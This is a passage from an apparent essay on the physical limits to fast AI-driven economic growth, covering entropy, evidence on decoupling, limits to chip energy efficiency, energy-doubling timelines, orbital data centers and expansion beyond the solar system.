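Georgescu-Roegen thought that an economy could not sustain even a constant use of energy and materials. His argument starts from entropy, which measures how much of a system's energy is no longer available to do work. Burning coal turns concentrated energy into lukewarm heat that nobody can use again. Metal also scatters as products rust and wear away, and collecting it takes more energy. Even an economy with a constant population and constant use of mined resources would therefore exhaust those resources. He concluded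 that people should use their iron for necessities such as plows rather than luxuries such as Rolls-Royces.

Nordhaus put the drag on growth from entropy at zero, because the drag from fuel depletion already includes it and sunlight is plentiful. Georgescu-Roegen agreed that sunlight is plentiful, estimating that all of Earth's natural resources are worth no more than a few days of it.

Lozada (2016) tries to combine his approach with standard economics. The solar system can undergo only a fixed amount of entropy change before heat death, and Lozada treats this as an exhaustible resource, like a stock of oil. Economic activity that uses it up faster leaves less for later generations. In practice, that loss must be tiny. The Sun radiates about 20 trillion times as much energy as people use, and sunlight that falls on a desert turns into heat whether or not a solar panel catches it first. Entropy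 is a good reason to expect the economy to depend on sunlight eventually, but it doesn't prevent throughput from staying level as long as the Sun shines steadily.

### Decoupling so far

The best evidence on decoupling comes from *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use and GHG emissions* (Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2020), which reviewed 835 of more than 11,000 references published since 1972. It found that relative decoupling was common for materials and greenhouse gases, but long-term absolute decoupling was rare.

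Output has not consistently grown faster than emissions or material use. World output grew by 3.5 percent a year between 1960 and 2014, while carbon dioxide emissions grew by 2.5 percent. But from 2000 to 2014, both grew by 2.8 percent a year. Material use grew more slowly than output for some decades after 1970, then about as fast from 2000. Countries generally reduced their total use of materials only when their economies were growing very slowly or shrinking.

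Some rich countries have recently cut carbon dioxide emissions while their economies grew. Part of the fall came from importing goods whose production caused emissions elsewhere. Emissions still fell, but by less, when counted for everything these countries consume. But an economy can cut emissions by switching from coal to solar power without using less energy, so falling emissions are weak evidence that output can grow faster than the use of energy and materials.

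Energy is harder to judge, because a joule of electricity is more useful than a joule of heat in warm water. Researchers also measure exergy, the most work that a given amount of energy could do. A kilowatt-hour of electricity has an exergy of one kilowatt-hour, while a kilowatt-hour of heat at 80 °C in a room at 20 °C has an exergy of only 0.17 kilowatt-hours. Useful exergy is the part that reaches the final task, such as turning a car's wheels or heating a furnace.

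Haberl and colleagues found that economic output has grown faster than the energy in fuels and other sources, but generally not faster than useful exergy, the useful work obtained from that energy. Better engines and power plants get more useful work from each tonne of fuel, and output has grown roughly in line with that work. But the evidence is mixed. A study of four countries found that useful work per unit of output started to fall in the 1970s.

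If better conversion of energy into useful work explains most of the past decoupling, the room for further decoupling is limited. Suppose a fifth of the energy people extract ends up as useful work. Perfect conversion would then allow output to rise only fivefold without using more energy, and an economy growing by 30 percent a year would reach that limit in about six years.

More recent figures show no sign of absolute decoupling worldwide. BOFIT found that energy demand and carbon dioxide emissions both rose in 2025. At the past rate of decoupling, an economy growing by 30 percent a year would need almost 30 percent more energy each year.

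That rate isn't an upper limit, because energy supply could expand during most of this period and firms had little reason to economize. Energy saving sped up after prices jumped in 1973, and a permanent limit on supply would create a stronger incentive to save. But the first years of a boom in robots and compute workers would look more like China's industrialization than like growth in a rich service economy. Haberl and colleagues report that material use in China often grew as fast as output, or faster. An automated economy would probably do the same while it built its factories and power systems, and decouple later, if at all.

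### More computation from each joule

Energy use per unit of output has fallen far more in computing than in any other economic activity. Most AI runs on graphics processors, whose operations per joule doubled about every 2.7 years in the 15 years before 2023. That is an improvement of 29 percent a year, almost enough for computation to grow by 30 percent a year on a constant electricity supply.

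Physics sets a minimum on the energy an ordinary chip needs. Erasing a bit means resetting it to zero whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. This lowers the entropy of the memory, and the surroundings have to gain at least as much entropy in the form of heat. The least heat possible is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. This is Landauer's limit. At room temperature it comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

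Real chips cannot get close to this limit with their present design. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how energy-efficient the standard chip technology could become. To hold a bit reliably, a transistor needs 10 to 100 times the minimum energy. Multiplying two four-bit numbers takes about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch each time, and control circuits can raise that number to several thousand.

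In many chips, wires use more energy than transistors, because a wire has to be charged to carry a signal. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), four times as much as an arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers. Better insulation could reduce the energy needed to charge a wire by at most a factor of four.

Ho and colleagues combine these energy requirements to estimate a maximum of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. Each operation would use roughly 70,000 times Landauer's minimum energy for one bit. The estimate is rough because the range for transistors alone covers a factor of more than 3,000. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, chips would reach the estimated maximum around 2044. If that pace has held since 2023, about a 90-fold improvement remains.

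Reversible computing could go further. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a circuit that keeps enough information to run backward can in principle use much less energy. The circuit recovers and reuses the energy stored in each transistor instead of releasing it as heat. To do this, it has to charge and discharge slowly. In simple designs, running ten times slower cuts the heat per operation by a factor of about ten, but the same work then takes ten times as many chips. Transistors also leak current constantly, which wastes more energy per operation when they run slowly.

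Such a design makes little sense while chips are expensive and electricity is cheap. It would become attractive if automated factories made chips cheaply and energy became the scarce input. But chipmakers would have to redesign their circuits substantially, so Ho and colleagues left reversible chips out of their estimate.

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations a task needs, which accounts for part of the rapid fall in the energy used for a given AI task. Each task needs some minimum amount of computation, so these gains cannot continue forever either. But there is no single minimum comparable to Landauer's limit, because the best possible algorithm differs for every task and is usually unknown. Harder tasks, such as the ones people now give to AI agents, may also offset the gains.

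### More thinking from the same power

At the central estimate, a compute worker that only thinks uses 90 watts. If whole servers became 200 times as efficient, it would use less than half a watt, and the electricity the world used in 2025 could run about 7 trillion such workers instead of 36 billion. If each worker also had a robot body, the number would rise only from 9.6 billion to 13 billion, because each body would still use 250 watts. Motors are already too close to perfect efficiency to offer a similar gain.

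The value of 200 times as much thinking depends on how well thinking can replace physical work. Suppose each accounts for half of output, and the amount of physical work stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is one, output rises 14-fold. If σ is 0.5, output doesn't quite double, however many more thinkers the economy adds. The second result is probably too pessimistic over decades, because the extra thinkers could design lighter robots, longer-lasting products and factories that waste less. They could also make things that people enjoy entirely on a screen, which require no physical work beyond keeping the servers running.

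## How long fast growth could last

Getting more value from each unit of energy can stretch a limited supply, but an economy that builds robots and factories as fast as it can will also need more energy. The world now uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (TW). How long that rate can grow depends on how many times it can double before reaching a ceiling and how long each doubling takes.

### Counting the doublings

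The thin solar film in the fastest power system considered earlier delivers about 40 watts per square meter. Covering all the world's land with it would supply 6,000 TW, or 300 times today's energy use, a little over eight doublings. This estimate is generous because it leaves no room for farms and assumes Norway is as sunny as the Sahara, but halving it would remove only one doubling. About 95,000 TW of sunlight reaches Earth's surface, including the oceans, and the Sun's total output is about 4 billion times larger.

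| Ceiling | Doublings from 20 TW | Years at 2 percent growth | Years at 20 percent | Years at 30 percent | Years if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar film on all land | 8 | 290 | 31 | 22 | 8 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth's surface | 12 | 430 | 46 | 32 | 12 |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | 1,500 | 170 | 120 | 44 |

As with the heat limits, the date when growth reaches a ceiling depends far more on the growth rate than on the ceiling's exact level. A tenfold error in the ceiling shifts that date by only nine years at 30 percent annual growth, but by 116 years at 2 percent.

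A fast-growing economy could also reach its energy limit with little warning. After ten years of growth at 30 percent a year, it would still be using less than 5 percent of the energy that solar film on all land could supply. If growth continued at that rate, it would be using all of it within another 12 years.

These dates assume that energy use grows as fast as output. That assumption matters much more at today's growth rates than at 30 percent a year. If energy use per unit of output falls by 2 percent a year, roughly the US rate since 1973, an economy growing by 2 percent a year needs no extra energy and never reaches any of the ceilings. An economy growing by 30 percent a year reaches the land ceiling after 24 years instead of 22. Even a thousandfold rise in the value people get from each unit of energy would add only ten doublings, or 26 years at 30 percent growth.

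### Published timelines

Recent work on AI and growth broadly agrees about how much energy there is. The dates differ because the assumed growth rates do.

Nachtrieb and Smith assume a constant growth rate, so the time left before a ceiling is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the ceiling to today's use, divided by the growth rate. At 1 percent a year, energy use would take about 900 years to equal all the sunlight that Earth intercepts and about 3,000 to equal the Sun's total output. At 15 percent, it would take about 60 and 200 years.

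The paper also calculates how long fusion fuel would last. The oceans contain enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to supply the world for 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use, but it would run out in less than 150 years if energy use grew 15 percent a year. In the paper's simulation, fusion keeps up with demand until the deuterium runs out around 2200, when energy use would be roughly 400,000 times the sunlight that Earth intercepts. That much energy could not be used on Earth, because the planet's surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's to radiate the heat. The paper derives a heat limit separately, but energy use in the simulation exceeds it.

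As in Nachtrieb and Smith's heat calculation, the 15 percent growth rate applies only to data centers. They list several things that could slow demand, including higher electricity prices and more efficient chips, but none of these changes the rate in their model. Their dates are correct if growth continues at that rate, but they are poor evidence about when any limit will actually constrain growth.

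Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, instead models growth that speeds up. It estimates that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, given cheap AI labor and current physical technology. Robots then get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. If their cost follows the pattern of the whole economy, it halves after every three doublings, which doubles the growth rate. The calculation ignores resource limits during growth and checks them at the end. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth powers robots that use 100 watts each, about as much as a human body. That would support 100 trillion robots, a billion times the number of humanoid robots built so far.

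A billionfold increase is 30 doublings, many more than the table gives, but the first 21 would only bring the robots' energy use up to what the world already uses for everything. The remaining nine are close to the figure for solar film on all land. Even nine is optimistic, because 5 percent of the sunlight is 10,000 TW, and supplying that much electricity with the film would mean covering half the Earth's surface, including a lot of ocean. The robots' factories would also need energy.

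If the speed-up continued as assumed, all 30 doublings would fit into six years, with robots doubling every few hours by the end. Forethought doesn't expect growth that fast and suggests a maximum of one doubling every few days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These animals show that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but robots would also need infrastructure such as power lines. Even the fastest solar design considered earlier would take about two weeks to double, and nobody has built it.

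In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect automated industry to grow until natural resources become scarce, with output doubling every few years or even every few months. They think this growth could continue to a very high plateau, but they give no date for it. They calculate that the world could increase its energy use a hundredfold by capturing the sunlight on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts. A hundredfold increase is less than seven doublings, which would take about 17 years at one doubling every two and a half years, or about three years at one every six months.

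The estimated area is much too small because the calculation assumes 500 watts of usable power per square meter. A sunny site receives about 200 watts averaged over day and night, and a panel converts only part of that. With the solar film, a hundredfold increase would take 50 million square kilometers, which is 14 percent of the oceans or nearly twice the world's barren land outside the ice sheets. At 30 percent growth, correcting the estimate shortens the boom by about seven years if the oceans are used, but it weakens the case for staying on land much more.

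MacAskill and Moorhouse also check whether there is enough copper. At 5.5 tonnes per megawatt, their solar farms would need 20 billion tonnes, about three times the reserves and resources they count. They reply that ordinary rock contains thousands of times as much as that. But if extracting copper from ordinary rock takes as much energy as estimated earlier, a solar farm would need more than 12 years to generate the energy used to extract its copper, which would hold growth below about 8 percent a year. Their other reply, that engineers would use less copper or replace it, is more convincing.

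### Data centers in orbit

An economy that runs short of sunlight or cooling on Earth can keep growing in space. Computing is a natural first industry to move, because a satellite can use its power in orbit and send down only data. Power for a steel mill on Earth would have to travel to the ground, where it would become heat.

Companies had begun testing hardware for orbital data centers by late 2026. A startup, Starcloud, has put an Nvidia H100 chip in orbit, according to *The hype is real for space-based data centres. So are the challenges* (Pan, 2026). Google launched a prototype satellite with four of its AI chips on October 1 (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). Google announced that the satellite had returned its first AI response within the month (Beals, 2026, *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*).

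SpaceX has much larger plans. It intends to launch its first AI satellite in late 2027, according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer*. In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission authorized it to launch up to a million of them. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* reports that SpaceX must start by November 2033 and have half in orbit by November 2038.

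The satellite design that SpaceX showed in June produces 150 kilowatts, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026). A million such satellites would supply 150 gigawatts, more than the IEA expects all the world's data centers to use in 2030. That could run about 1.7 billion compute workers that only think, at 90 watts per worker. But it would add less than 1 percent to the world's energy use, and an economy growing by 30 percent a year would need that much additional energy every ten days or so.

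Whether anyone builds solar power in space on a large scale depends mainly on the price of reaching orbit. Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) calculate in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* that a panel in the right orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth. At today's launch price of roughly $1,500 per kilogram, the extra energy isn't worth the cost. Solar power in space would cost the same as off-grid power on Earth at about $250 per kilogram, and less than power from any current source at about $50. Reaching those launch prices depends almost entirely on SpaceX making its Starship rocket as reusable as its current Falcon.

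Estimates of the satellites' weight also differ. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) uses Elon Musk's figure of 10,000 tonnes per gigawatt and an expected launch price of $200 per kilogram. Launching a gigawatt would then cost $2 billion, which is modest next to the cost of a data center. But Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, adds up the panels, batteries, radiators and spacecraft and gets 34,000 to 59,000 tonnes per gigawatt. At 40,000 tonnes, launching a gigawatt would cost $8 billion at the expected price and $60 billion at today's price.

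Turyshev finds that satellites of that weight can compete with data centers on Earth only if building and launching them costs no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total. The public price of a dedicated Falcon 9 launch is 3.4 to 13.5 times as much, not counting the satellite. Google's head of data center energy has said that computing in space could cost up to 100 times as much as on Earth, according to The Information's *Google Energy Chief*. Turyshev's weights seem the safer basis for a forecast because they include parts that quick estimates tend to miss.

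Cooling is a smaller problem than people often assume, although Pan argues that it may be the industry's biggest obstacle. Turyshev's design needs only about 2,500 square meters of radiator per megawatt, less than half the area of its solar panels. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that light carbon-fiber radiators could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, compared with about 13 on the International Space Station. At that performance, radiators would account for only 2 to 5 percent of the total cost. Such radiators are physically possible, but nobody has deployed them at the necessary scale, so the estimate could prove optimistic.

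Technicians can't replace failed chips in orbit as they do on Earth, so the power and cooling that served those chips go to waste. Parrack and Moorhouse assume that 9 percent of chips fail each year, which means launching almost 40 percent more supporting hardware over five years. Limited bandwidth between satellites would also make it hard to train large models in orbit. This matters less for compute workers, since most of their computing would go to running existing models.

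Parrack and Moorhouse expect little of the world's computing to be in orbit before 2030, but think most new capacity could go there during the 2030s. Their forecast assumes no transformative AI. They suggest that a very fast boom might delay the move to orbit, because companies in a hurry would first burn more oil and gas on Earth. Getting permission could become a problem in orbit too. Astronomers told CBS News in *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?* that people everywhere would be able to see the satellites.

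### The rest of the solar system

Doubling today's energy supply from orbit would take 800 million tonnes of satellites at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, or eight million flights carrying 100 tonnes each. If each flight burned 1,000 tonnes of methane, which is roughly the plan for Starship, its fuel would contain as much energy as the satellites on board produce in about eight months. Having to recover that energy would still allow growth of 30 percent a year, but not doubling every few weeks.

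An economy could avoid most of that cost by mining the Moon and asteroids and building its satellites there. It would need to build mines, refineries and chip factories in space, which is a far bigger step than launching data centers.

Using the Sun's whole output would also require an enormous amount of material. A film of 100 grams per square meter surrounding the Sun at Earth's distance would have about 40 percent of the Moon's mass. Complete satellites of the kind Turyshev describes would have about a third of Earth's mass. Collectors nearer the Sun could be smaller, but they would be hotter. The 44 doublings are therefore an upper limit that assumes very light equipment and no losses. An economy might run out of convenient material several doublings earlier.

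### Why growth slows beyond the solar system

Other stars offer far more energy, but it takes time to reach them. Suppose ships leave the Sun in all directions at a constant speed v. After t years they have reached everything within a distance vt, so the volume they have reached is

V = (4/3)π(vt)³

The volume grows with the cube of time, and its growth rate is

(dV/dt) / V = 3/t

If stars are evenly spread, the energy within reach can grow by no more than 30 percent a year after ten years, 3 percent after a century and 0.3 percent after a thousand years. Faster ships reach more stars by any given date, but their speed doesn't affect the growth rate.

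Nachtrieb and Smith work out where this limit ends exponential growth. If energy use grows at a rate r, the radius of the settled region has to grow at r/3. Its edge therefore moves outward at rX/3, where X is the radius, and it would have to exceed the speed of light, c, once

X > 3c/r

At 2 percent growth, this happens about 150 light-years from the Sun. At 30 percent, it happens at 11 light-years. For an economy that doubles every year, it happens at 4.3 light-years, about the distance to the nearest star system. So the faster an economy grows, the less other stars can extend its growth at that rate. At 15 percent, the limit is 20 light-years away, and the stars within that distance would allow only about seven doublings beyond the Sun's output.

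Expanding across the whole galaxy would allow about 35 more doublings. But the galaxy's far edge is some 75,000 light-years away, so even at the speed of light those doublings would average at least 2,000 years each, or about 0.03 percent growth a year. Growth would be uneven, with most of it coming early.

### Which limit comes first

For an economy that stays on Earth, the order in which it reaches limits depends on its energy source. With fossil fuels, carbon dioxide emissions and oil shortages become limits within a few doublings. Solar farms like today's could supply about 220 TW from the world's barren land, which is only three and a half doublings from today's energy use. Beyond that, the economy would need better panels, or solar farms on farmland or at sea. Fission and fusion need little land, but after fewer than seven doublings their waste heat would warm the planet about as much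 as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

Gradually diminishing returns from scarce land may come later than any of these limits. If land's share of income is 5 percent, capital must double 20 times before output per unit of capital halves, and an economy on Earth would run out of sunlight first if its energy use doubled as often. If the share is 20 percent, output per unit of capital halves after only five doublings, which could slow the boom well before it reached a physical ceiling. Construction delays and permits could slow growth from the first year, so the economy would reach each limit later, but the limits themselves would be no lower.

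If energy use grows as fast as the economy, ten years of growth at 30 percent a year takes fewer than four doublings of energy use. That would be slightly more energy than solar farms like today's could supply if they covered the world's barren land. Thirty years takes 11 doublings, which would bring energy use close to all the sunlight that reaches Earth's surface. A century takes 38 and would need industry across much of the solar system. Two centuries would take 76, which is out of reach even if industry expanded as fast as physics allows. With a fixed energy supply, an economy growing at 30 percent a year would have to get about 14 times as much value from each unit of energy every ten years.
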